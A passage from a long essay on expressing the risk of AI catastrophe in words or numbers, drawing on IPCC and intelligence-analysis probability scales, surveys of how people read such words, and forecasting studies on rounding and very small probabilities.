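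Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors who know enough to give a probability range, such as 90–95 percent, instead of a term from the table. They also ask authors to explain the evidence and reasoning behind each main finding. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it, which might have helped Sherman Kent's board.

The guidance would be hard to apply in a similar report on AI catastrophe. When scientists understand a process poorly, authors are supposed to give only a summary such as "limited evidence, low agreement", without a likelihood or confidence level. That might well apply to how people could lose control of AI. But the guidance also encourages authors to cover improbable outcomes with very serious consequences, with numbers where possible, and allows them to base a likelihood on expert opinion.

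Readers easily confuse the two scales, partly because the IPCC once defined confidence numerically. In its 2007 assessment, "very high confidence" meant at least a 9 in 10 chance of being correct. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), which compares the old and new approaches, says that the panel's three working groups had also used the scales differently. The 2010 guidance keeps the same confidence terms but tells authors not to read them as probabilities.

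The layout of the reports adds to the problem. Authors often put "(high confidence)" after a general statement, which Future Earth's *Medium confusion* says just seems like saying "we think that". When a likelihood term appears without a confidence level, readers are supposed to know that confidence is high or very high.

Even IPCC authors mix up the panel's scales for likelihood and confidence. For *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked experts working on the panel's sixth assessment what range of probabilities best represented "likely" or "very unlikely" when paired with different levels of confidence. For "likely", 50 percent of the answers fell within the official range when confidence was high, but only 18 percent did when it was medium. For "very unlikely", the share fell from 42 to 20 percent. With medium confidence,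 the experts also gave wider ranges, with both ends closer to 50 percent.

Their answers are understandable, because someone who hears that the evidence for "very unlikely" is only middling may suspect that the true probability is higher. But "very unlikely" officially means 0–10 percent at any level of confidence. Janzwood's interviews for *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) found that some authors treated the two scales as interchangeable, while others thought of confidence as a separate judgment about the quality of a likelihood estimate.

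### How official and company documents describe the risk from AI

The nearest thing to an IPCC report on AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped to produce. In its executive summary, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that some risks are already causing harm, while others "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise". This describes how bad the outcomes could be, but not how probable they are. They also consider it plausible that AI progress will slow down by 2030, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, but they don't rank the three. Yet one stated purpose of the report is to help institutions act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. For this edition, Bengio and colleagues drew on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

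The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to estimate the probability and severity of the most serious harms, but lets them use numbers or words. In a 2025 report on whether its models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe, Anthropic judged the risk "very low", though not completely negligible, and gave no overall percentage.

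That conclusion is compatible with the estimate of over 10 percent from Evan Hubinger, who works for Anthropic. The company was assessing models it had already built, while Hubinger was talking about all the AI systems anyone might build within a decade. But because Anthropic gave no number, nobody can work out how much of the larger risk it thinks its own models account for.

The published scales don't help, because "very low" isn't a likelihood term on any of them. The IPCC uses it only to describe levels of confidence. The closest likelihood term is "very unlikely", which means 0–10 percent to the IPCC and 5–20 percent to American intelligence analysts. A company could hardly defend releasing a model with a 5 percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so Anthropic presumably means something much smaller.

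The size of a "very low" risk matters when companies keep releasing new models. If 30 models have independent risks of 1 in 1,000 each, the combined risk is about 3 percent, but if "very low" means 1 in 50, it is about 45 percent.

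## Whether listeners understand probability words alike

Sherman Kent's colleagues meant anything from 20 to 80 percent by "a serious possibility", but he had only informally polled one small board. Researchers have since asked thousands of people to put numbers on such words. If most listeners gave roughly the same answers, someone who called AI catastrophe "unlikely" would convey nearly as much without a number.

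### How professionals read the words

In 1977 Scott Barclay and colleagues published an experiment with 23 NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports. Heuer (1999) retells it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* as a warning to CIA analysts. The officers read sentences such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia", which differed only in the probability phrase, and wrote down the percentage they took each one to mean. They knew Kent's scale but did not follow it, and although they largely agreed about "better than even", they differed widely on most other phrases.

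Heuer also describes an analyst who had written that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week". The analyst said he meant a chance of about 30 percent, but a colleague who had helped him prepare the article thought it was about 80 percent. Both believed they agreed until someone asked them for numbers.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a larger survey, answered by 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts' questionnaire listed 41 expressions and, for each, offered chances from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, or "not applicable". Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 percent of answers fell within 10 points of the most common one, and 16 of the 41 expressions met that standard.

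| Phrase | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it | Policy officers' most common answer | Policy officers within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Some slight chance | 10% | 77% | 10% | 79% |
| Could | 50% | 60% | 50% | 56% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
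| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

Kent's critics were partly right that ordinary words can convey probability. Analysts and officials understood "probably" and "unlikely" in much the same way without any official table, but they disagreed about vaguer expressions common in warnings, such as "could" and "serious possibility". Only one of the 303 respondents thought that no number suited any of the phrases, although Wark suspected that many opponents of numbers had not returned the questionnaire.

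Doctors seem to agree less. For *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted*, Ott (2021) asked 131 American-trained physicians to put a number or a range on 27 words. "Possible" averaged 35 percent with a standard deviation of 23 points, so answers of 12 and 58 percent were both fairly ordinary. Ott concludes that doctors misunderstand such words more than 90 percent of the time.

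That is too strong, because Ott counted every answer that differed from the most common one as a disagreement. The most common answer for "unlikely" was 10 percent, so a doctor who said 15 percent was among the 77 percent who disagreed. Wark allowed a difference of 10 percentage points either way and found that 80 percent of analysts agreed about "unlikely". Ott's survey also included no writers whose meaning the doctors could have misunderstood.

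Different groups often give similar average answers when asked what a probability word means. O'Brien (1989) asked 56 British general practitioners to rate 23 phrases they might use to tell a patient about a side effect. Individual doctors' answers varied a good deal, but the median answers for several phrases matched those from other medical studies. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 19 professional avalanche forecasters put "likely" at 48 percent on average, and 112 members of the public put it at 50. But individual forecasters' answers ranged from 8 to 64 percent.

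The similar averages help someone who wants to know roughly what a hundred experts think about AI, but they are not much use for interpreting one expert. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019), several reviews have concluded that each person uses a word like "likely" fairly consistently, but that one may mean at least 50 percent by it and another at least 75. Someone who knows a speaker well might therefore learn what the speaker means by such words, but most people who read a warning about AI have never heard of its author.

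### Whether an official scale helps

A published scale could in principle remove these differences, since readers could look up each word. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this with the IPCC's likelihood terms. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and give, for each one, their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's authors had in mind.

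One group saw only the sentences. Another saw the official table first and could reopen it at any time. The researchers then counted how many people gave a range entirely within the official one.

| Term | Official range | Inside the range, without the table | Inside the range, with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9% | 24% |
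| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 5% | 8% |

This is a strict test, because someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 2 to 12 percent would fail it. But even among people who had the table, 52 percent gave a range for "very unlikely" that was entirely above 10 percent.

Some of the sentences were also hard to read. The researchers had reworded four of them to get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", which produced double negatives such as "It is very unlikely that hot extremes ... will not continue to become more frequent". These could have confused people, but the answers did not differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

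The result also held outside Illinois. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) later put the total at almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people understood the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean about 70 percent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. *Lost in translation* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the official ranges and varied more, which is a bad sign for any international report on AI that relies on such a scale.

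Because of this drift towards the middle, a scientist who calls warming "very likely" will sound less sure than intended, and one who calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely" will seem to think it more probable than they do. People who think the risk is tiny therefore have at least as much reason to state a number as people who think it is large.

Psychologists tested NATO's scale, which defines "unlikely" as 10 to 40 percent and "likely" as 60 to 90 percent. They showed 1,202 people in Canada and the United States the scale, then an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the chance that half of the civilians would survive, or that half would die, as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as NATO's range for that word, or as both. Among people who saw only the word, the median answer was about 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely", even though they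 had just read the scale.

Many of these people may not have been estimating a probability. About 11 percent of those who saw only the word answered 50 percent and gave no range around it, compared with 0.3 percent of those who saw numbers. The word "half" in the forecast may also have suggested 50 percent to people who saw no other number. When the researchers left out everyone who had answered 50 percent, the median answers fell inside NATO's ranges. An official scale therefore works for some readers, but others never translate the word into a probability.

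The American intelligence scale did better in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). When people saw its terms on their own, they gave numbers that corresponded reasonably well with the official bands. "Roughly even chance" matched almost perfectly. The match was weaker at the ends of the scale, where people put "almost no chance" higher than the official 1 to 5 percent and "almost certainly" lower than the official 95 to 99 percent.

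If people won't learn the official meanings, an organisation could choose meanings that people already have in mind. Ho, Budescu, Dhami and Mandel (2015) built such a scale in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each probability from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10, could replace each probability phrase. The scale gives each phrase the range of probabilities that it fits better than any other phrase does.

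The researchers then compared this scale with the answers of 27 British analysts. On average, 79 percent of the answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 53 percent for the American scale and 56 percent for the British scale then in use. A scale for the IPCC's terms, built in a similar way from Americans' answers, raised agreement among British and Australian readers from about a quarter to between 40 and 50 percent.

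A scale that follows ordinary usage is less useful for rare disasters. One such scale, for the IPCC's terms, defines "very unlikely" as 0 to 15 percent, so it would use the same words for a 1-in-10,000 and a 10 percent chance of human extinction. The Canadian analysts' best number for "remote chance" averaged 23 percent, although a few high answers probably raised that average. They also could not give a probability between 0 and 10 percent, where many estimates of AI catastrophe lie.

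### Printing the number beside the word

Heuer advised analysts to put a number in brackets after a probability phrase, for example "little chance (less than one in four)". The international study tested this format by showing half the participants sentences with terms such as "very likely (greater than 90%)". For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the share of answers inside the official range roughly doubled, from less than a fifth to about a third. The participants' ranges also narrowed, and speakers of different languages agreed with each other more.

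Even so, most answers for every term fell outside the range printed in the sentence. Some participants may have given their own opinion of the climate instead of what the authors meant. Ho and colleagues note that people's politics and environmental attitudes affect how they interpret such statements.

A probability word may add nothing once a sentence includes a number. In the NATO experiment, people who saw "60%–90%" alone understood the forecast as well as those who saw "likely" with the same range. Patients' leaflets may also pair a word with a number, describing a side effect as "common (up to 1 in 10)". In a study of the side effects of a cancer treatment, people who saw both overestimated the risk far more than those who saw only the number.

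The official range can also mislead when it only defines the word. Suppose a company puts the chance that its model will cause a catastrophe at 0.1 percent and writes "very unlikely (0–10%)", following the IPCC's table. A reader who assumes the truth is near the middle will take the risk to be 5 percent, fifty times the company's estimate. The range looks like the company's uncertainty about its own model, but it is only the IPCC's definition of "very unlikely". Budescu recommends letting authors print a narrower range when they have good grounds for one. The company could then write "very unlikely (about 0.1%)".

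*Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes a "fuzzy" pie chart that shows probabilities without words or numbers. Each outcome has a slice, and the slice's colour fades to show how uncertain its size is. This might suit an election with three candidates, but a 1 percent risk would take up less than 4 degrees of the circle, and most readers could not tell it from half a percent.

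### The direction of a phrase

Two phrases can express the same probability but imply different advice. Suppose a doctor thinks a treatment has a 10 percent chance of working. If she says "there is a small chance it will work", her patient will probably expect her to give reasons for trying it, but if she says "it is unlikely to work", the patient will expect reasons against. In papers from 1995 and 1999, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this property directionality and argued that it allows phrases to carry implicit recommendations.

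A scale with numerical ranges doesn't remove the difference. If a table defined both "a small chance" and "unlikely" as 5 to 20 percent, a minister told there was "a small chance" of AI catastrophe might still ask what could be done about it, while one told it was "unlikely" might move on to the next item. This is a particular problem for intelligence agencies, which are supposed to leave policy to others.

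A plain "10 percent" sways listeners less in either direction, although a speaker can still sway them by saying "only 10 percent" or "as much as 10 percent". Campaigners who want to give advice along with their estimate can do so in a separate sentence, which lets a listener accept the estimate but reject the advice.

### Why people still use words, and how they misread numbers

Several experiments since the 1980s have found that most people prefer to state probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. In one sample of tweets from the US National Weather Service, 99.9 percent of the forecasts that expressed a probability did so in words. Patients generally want numbers, alone or alongside words, according to the studies of preferences collected in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (2021). Words come more easily to speakers and make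 it harder to show later that a forecast was wrong.

People who prefer probability words can reply that listeners work out what a speaker means from context. "A slight chance of snow" suggests a higher probability in Oslo in January than in Rome in May, and a listener who knows both cities will adjust easily. The evidence on how much context matters is mixed. Wark put some of the phrases into sentences from real intelligence documents and found that the most common answers stayed within 10 points of those for the same phrases alone. Other researchers have found that people interpret a phrase differently depending on how common the event usually is and how severe it would be.

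Context helps only when speaker and listener know roughly the same things about the subject. There is no record of AI catastrophes to consult, so listeners rely on what they already believe. Heuer called probability words "empty shells" that readers fill with their own expectations, and thought this might be why many officials said they learned little from intelligence reports. Someone who already fears AI can hear "a real risk" as confirmation that AI will probably go wrong, while someone who doesn't can hear it as a polite mention of a remote possibility, and both will think the speaker agrees with them.

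Numbers can be misunderstood too. Ho and colleagues point out that people may take a figure such as 30 percent to mean exactly, about, at least or at most 30 percent. Evan Hubinger, for example, gave his estimate as "more than 10 percent", which is compatible with both 11 and 60 percent, and some headlines shortened it to "10%". If he had a particular figure or an upper limit in mind, stating it would have prevented both problems.

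Yet people misread numbers much less than words. In the NATO experiment, people who saw a numerical range could tell a low probability from a high one, but the group that saw only words, taken as a whole, could not. An official list of words also doesn't remove the disadvantage of people who struggle with arithmetic. In *Verbal probabilities*, people with better number skills kept closer to the American scale, with a moderate correlation of 0.25. The European Food Safety Authority adapted the IPCC's scale for its own use, but acknowledges in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that research on such scales consistently criticises the use of words alone.

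A listener may understand correctly that an expert means 10 percent, but the expert's estimate may still be badly wrong. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022) notes that people's intuitive probability estimates tend to be overconfident.

### "Serious", "non-zero" and "very low"

None of these surveys used sentences about AI, so they can only suggest how people understand the phrases common in that debate. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has said that he only wants to point to a serious risk, and he puts the probability at 10 to 20 percent. The closest phrase in the surveys is "a serious possibility", which the analysts in Wark's survey most often took to mean 60 percent and the policy officers 70 percent. Someone who took Hinton to mean 60 percent would overestimate his p(doom) by a factor of three to six.

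"Serious" is also ambiguous in a way that "likely" is not, because it can describe how bad an outcome would be. A 1 percent chance of extinction is serious in that sense, and a 0.1 percent chance perhaps is too. If two people agree that AI poses "a serious risk" but give no numbers, they have no reason to notice that one of them thinks disaster is more likely than not and the other thinks it very improbable but worth preventing.

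"Non-zero" excludes only impossibility, so it fits a one-in-a-billion chance as well as an even one. "Possible" excludes just as little, yet the physicians in Ott's survey gave it an average of 35 percent, so some listeners may well take "non-zero" to mean a substantial risk. Others will recognise it as a way of declining to estimate. The word suggests that the speaker takes the risk seriously more clearly than it suggests how large the risk is, since people who call the risk non-zero usually go on to argue for doing something about it.

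Anthropic called the risk from its models "very low" but not completely negligible. The first phrase plays the risk down while the second draws attention to it, and a reader could quote either one. Readers will probably also think the risk is higher than the company does. People in the health studies took "rare" to mean about 10 percent on average, whereas European medicine leaflets use it for side effects that affect at most 1 patient in 1,000.

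Heuer gives the example of an ambassador who reads that there is "little chance" of a terrorist attack on the embassy. If the ambassador already thinks the chance is at most 1 in 100, he may do very little. He may do a great deal if he thinks it could be as high as 1 in 4. A regulator who reads that a new AI model poses a "very low" risk of catastrophe faces the same ambiguity. The company could remove this ambiguity by adding "less than 1 in 1,000", or whatever limit it believes.

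## How much information rough estimates carry

A listener can understand "10 percent" perfectly and still learn little from it if the speaker could just as easily have said 2 or 50. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", since the analyst is relying on gut feeling either way. If he is right, rounding forecasts should not make them less accurate, which researchers can test.

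### The rounding test

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) ran this check in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, Philip Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournaments. Between 2011 and 2015, the project's 1,832 forecasters made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

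They first calculated Brier scores for the original forecasts. Then they divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into bands, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, and calculated the scores again. This replacement is called coarsening. With three equal bands, every forecast above 67 percent becomes 83.3 percent.

Rounding a forecast can worsen or improve its score. Rounding 97 percent to 83.3 percent worsens the score from 0.0009 to 0.028 if the event happens, but improves it from 0.94 to 0.69 if it doesn't. Rounding therefore does harm on balance only if the extra confidence in people's more extreme forecasts is justified.

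The researchers chose the numbers of bands to match how analysts write. Phrases such as "we judge" divide the scale into two, because a reader learns from them only that the analyst thinks a statement is probably true. Low, moderate and high confidence make three bands, if readers treat them as levels of probability, as many do. The official American terms, from "remote" to "almost certain", make seven. The last three columns below show how much worse the Brier scores became on average across the questions.

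| Forecasters | Average Brier score before rounding | Two bands | Three bands | Seven official bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 31.4% | 11.8% | 0.7% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 48.6% | 17.8% | 0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 562% | 236% | 6.1% |

Even forecasts by untrained people working alone lost 15 percent of their accuracy when the researchers reduced them to "probably" and "probably not". The numbers were rough, but they carried more information than whether an event was more likely than not.

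The figure of 562 percent overstates the loss, because a few questions with tiny scores can pull up the average. Superforecasters were often nearly certain and right, which gave them scores close to zero, and even a small increase in such a score is large in percentage terms. For example, a forecast of 2 percent for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. With two bands, the forecast becomes 25 percent and scores 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. The loss is still heavy on the median question, where superforecasters' scores became 142 percent worse with two bands and 55 percent worse with three.

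People who prefer official words can cite the last column. A loss of 0.7 percent would take a Brier score from 0.153 to 0.154. The loss was too consistent to be chance, but it was very small. An agency whose analysts write "we judge" would therefore gain much more by adopting the seven terms than by then switching from those terms to percentages. This is true even of superforecasters, although they would gain more than others from the second step.

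Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal bands into which forecasts could be rounded without measurably reducing their accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3, or bands about nine percentage points wide. For a man with an average record who was not a superforecaster, their statistical model implies fewer than four. That figure may be too low, because small losses of accuracy are harder to detect in people who made fewer forecasts. Still, these results give little support for distinguishing 12 percent from 13. Most participants didn't try to, and about three quarters of all forecasts were multiples of 5 percent.

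Skill with numbers and level of education did not predict how many bands a person could use, once the researchers took overall accuracy into account. An hour's training in probability and working in a team both did. Sherman Kent thought his profession was divided into poets and mathematicians, but these results suggest that numbers need not be left to the mathematicians.

### What the test leaves out

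On average, people made these forecasts 76 days before the question closed. The researchers found that precision helped with harder forecasts as well as easy ones, such as near-certain forecasts made in the final two weeks. But the time from now to the year 2100 is roughly 350 times as long as the average forecast in the study covered. Participants could also learn from how earlier questions had turned out, which nobody can do with human extinction.

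The study probably understates how much accuracy is lost when forecasters use words instead of numbers, because rounding a forecast to the midpoint of a band assumes that the reader knows the official table and applies it correctly. If an analyst puts an event at 10 percent and writes "very unlikely", such a reader would take it to mean 12.5 percent, the middle of the American band, but another reader might take it to mean 30 percent. If the analyst's 10 percent is right, the second reader's expected Brier score worsens by 64 times as much as the first reader's. David Budescu's experiments with the climate panel's terms suggest that many readers resemble the second one.

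Friedman and colleagues had good reason to round numbers instead of scoring words, because nobody can score "high confidence" without knowing whether the analyst meant 70 or 90 percent.

### Why ratios matter near zero

The Brier score measures errors in percentage points, which makes it a poor guide to errors about very small risks. If the real probability is p and someone states q, the expected Brier score is worse than the best possible one by

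(q − p)².

For the logarithmic score, the expected loss is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Stating a 1 percent risk as 3 percent and stating a 50 percent risk as 52 percent are both errors of two percentage points. The error adds the same amount to expected Brier loss in both cases, but different amounts to expected logarithmic loss.

| Real probability | Stated probability | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
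|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.0004 | 0.0008 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 50% | 59% | 0.0081 | 0.016 |

A 3 percent chance of extinction means three times as many expected deaths as a 1 percent chance, while hardly any decision depends on whether a risk is 50 or 52 percent. A 10 percent chance means ten times as many expected deaths as a 1 percent chance. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know the ratio between the estimates, which the logarithmic score reflects better than the Brier score does. Mistaking a 1 percent risk for a 10 percent one adds only 0.0081 to the expected Brier score, about a twentieth of the average forecaster's total in the rounding study.

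The small loss of accuracy from using the seven official bands is therefore little reassurance to people concerned with unlikely disasters. On the American scale, "remote" means 1 to 5 percent. No term covers anything lower, so an analyst who puts a risk at 0.1 percent would presumably have to call it "remote" as well. For a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people in the world, "remote" would then cover both 8 million expected deaths and 400 million. If a reader took "remote" to mean 2.5 percent when the real risk was 0.1 percent, the expected Brier loss would be only 0.0006, even though the reader would be overestimating the risk by a factor of 25.

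The researchers repeated part of their analysis with the logarithmic score, but first had to change every forecast of 0 percent to 1 percent, because a single wrong forecast of zero would have scored minus infinity. Their results therefore can't show whether anyone can tell a 0.1 percent risk from a 1 percent risk.

In one test, the researchers divided the scale into seven equal bands, with "remote" covering 0 to 14 percent. Rounding the superforecasters' estimates within that band made their Brier scores 86 percent worse on average and 32 percent worse at the median. Rounding in the middle band, around 50 percent, made the scores only 1.8 percent worse on average. So the difference between superforecasters' estimates of, say, 2 percent and 12 percent carries a lot of information.

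For forecasters in general, rounding these low estimates worsened the average Brier score by 3.4 percent but slightly improved the median. The median logarithmic score improved by 7.5 percent. Many forecasters had evidently given estimates closer to zero than their knowledge justified, and would have scored better by saying 7 percent every time. How much information a low estimate of AI risk carries may therefore depend heavily on who gives it.

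### Asking for very small probabilities

Such estimates can be unstable, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it surveyed 912 college graduates to compare them with the experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament. The median graduate gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2 percent chance of extinction caused by AI.

The institute then surveyed the same group again, this time showing them ten examples of known probabilities. For example, a tossed coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, a person has a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president of the United States. This time people had to fill in the missing number in "1 in X".

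| Event by 2100 | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as odds, after the examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

For AI, the change lowers the expected deaths from 160 million to fewer than 300. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed these results in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He thinks people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. The first answers were close to those of the tournament's experts and superforecasters, so he thinks the drop should also make people pause before relying on those groups' figures.

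The graduates may not have really believed the risk was 1 in 30 million. When the institute removed the lowest probability from its list of examples, it found that several people were simply choosing the lowest one shown. Karger says they may have been badly calibrated or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. Asking for a percentage can instead make answers too high, because someone who wants to say "hardly any chance" may think of 1 percent as the smallest ordinary answer.

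The institute also changed the format and the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which had the larger effect. It could separate the effects by showing one group the same examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003 percent, and asking another group for odds after showing it only common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

Examples can also push estimates up. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed it was below 1 in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she said it changed her mind because she suspected fatal stings were slightly more common.

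By the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the second version of the question on experts or superforecasters. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect on these groups to be smaller than on the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. Another participant replied that even a far smaller effect could change the experts' estimates by a factor of thousands.

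Other research suggests that expertise is only a partial protection. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) describes a survey in which some AI researchers gave the probability that an AI milestone would happen by a certain year, and others gave the year by which it would reach a certain probability. The two versions should produce the same forecast, but the answers differed on every such question. The survey's organisers averaged the two. The questions were not about tiny risks, but the answers show that specialists' numbers can also depend on the wording.

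Doctors have had trouble estimating the probabilities of rare events even in their own specialty. For *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), researchers asked specialists in cancer of the oesophagus to mark probabilities on a line from 0 to 1. The doctors felt that the line gave them little guidance, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. The researchers also asked them to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, but the disease is so rare in the Netherlands that this was hard or impossible. Comparisons with lotteries, a standard way to measure how likely someone thinks an event is, took too long and involved situations that the doctors could barely imagine. AI researchers are unlikely to find it easier to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, since they have never seen one.

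Several kinds of error push low estimates up. Studies summarised in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* found that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and to avoid answers near 0 or 1. A small probability also leaves more room for error above it than below it. If half of a group overstated a 1 percent risk tenfold and the other half understated it tenfold, their estimates of 10 percent and 0.1 percent would average about 5 percent.

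But people can also err in the opposite direction. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, a post about plans for its next tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) write that people mostly treat very unlikely events as having zero probability, but give them too much weight when asked about them, as they are in a survey about extinction. One commenter on the post thought that people who really believed the probability was 0.000001 percent would often say 0.001 percent, but seldom the reverse. Another suspected that respondents may have been estimating the chance of losing 99 percent of the population, whereas the XPT defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, a loss of 99.99994 percent.

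The institute planned to test forecasters on small probabilities in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. Researchers can also use real causes of death with good statistics. Karger described an early experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, though it had only a few hundred participants at that point. It is also unclear how much a superforecaster's methods help with rare, extreme events, a question that *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) leaves open in its defence of superforecasting against the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors.

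A very low estimate also requires a very reliable argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about the Large Hadron Collider, as did the speaker whom Yudkowsky criticised. If the argument behind a tiny probability is more likely to contain a mistake than the disaster is to happen, the figure is suspect. The same reasoning applies to someone who has worked out that AI has a 1 in 30 million chance of causing extinction. If she allows a 1 percent chance that her reasoning is wrong, and thinks that the risk would then be 1 percent, her overall estimate should be about

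0.99 × 1/30,000,000 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 1/10,000.

This is more than 3,000 times her original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she has made a mistake. She could defend 1 in 30 million only if she were almost certain of her argument or believed the risk would be tiny even if the argument failed.

### What an AI estimate can separate

The rounding study suggests that people who have thought about a question can usually distinguish at least a few broad levels of probability, and that the best can distinguish about eleven. If people can distinguish even a few levels when the question is about AI, Evan Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "above 95 percent" reflect different beliefs and not just different ways of using numbers, but the difference between 10 and 13 percent probably means nothing.

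When an estimate is below a few percent, it is much harder to tell how much of it reflects belief and how much reflects the way the question was asked. At the end of the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Both groups answered the same question, so the experts were clearly more worried. But the 0.38 percent figure is weak evidence that superforecasters would reject 0.04 percent, because nobody knows what they would have said if the institute had asked for odds.

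That uncertainty can affect even modest policies. A government might be able to eliminate the risk of extinction from AI by spending $3 billion on a precaution. This would cost less than $20 per expected death prevented if the risk is 2 percent, the graduates' first answer, but about $11 million if it is 1 in 30 million. By contrast, an official whose estimate of 10 percent is off by a factor of three in either direction would still find the precaution extremely cheap.

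People who give a low estimate can make it more informative by checking it against risks of known size. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack at 1 in 3.5 million and in a flood at 1 in 8 million. These figures give a sense of how small 1 in a million is, but they can't show where AI belongs on the scale because they come from counting past deaths. People can also start by choosing an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down, as a commenter suggested to the institute.

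It also helps to state the result in more than one form, such as "2 percent, or 2 in every 100", as *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends. A speaker comparing several risks should use the same denominator for each, because some people think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. For example, "200 in 10,000 for AI and 5 in 10,000 for an asteroid" is easier to follow than "1 in 50 and 1 in 2,000".

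Someone might say that AI has a 2 percent chance of causing human extinction, then hear the odds of being killed by lightning. If they switch to 1 in a million, they had only meant that extinction seemed unlikely. If they keep their estimate, they are claiming that AI is thousands of times more likely to wipe out humanity than lightning is to kill any one person, and listeners can reasonably ask why.

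## What numbers reveal behind shared warnings

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the first names listed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the organisers said they wanted to make it easier for people to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, which can be difficult.

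### What the signatories believed

Nobody had to give a probability in order to sign, but several signatories have given one elsewhere.

| Signatory | Date | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | March 2023 | The race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction | None | About 2% |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | Within about 100 years | 10% |
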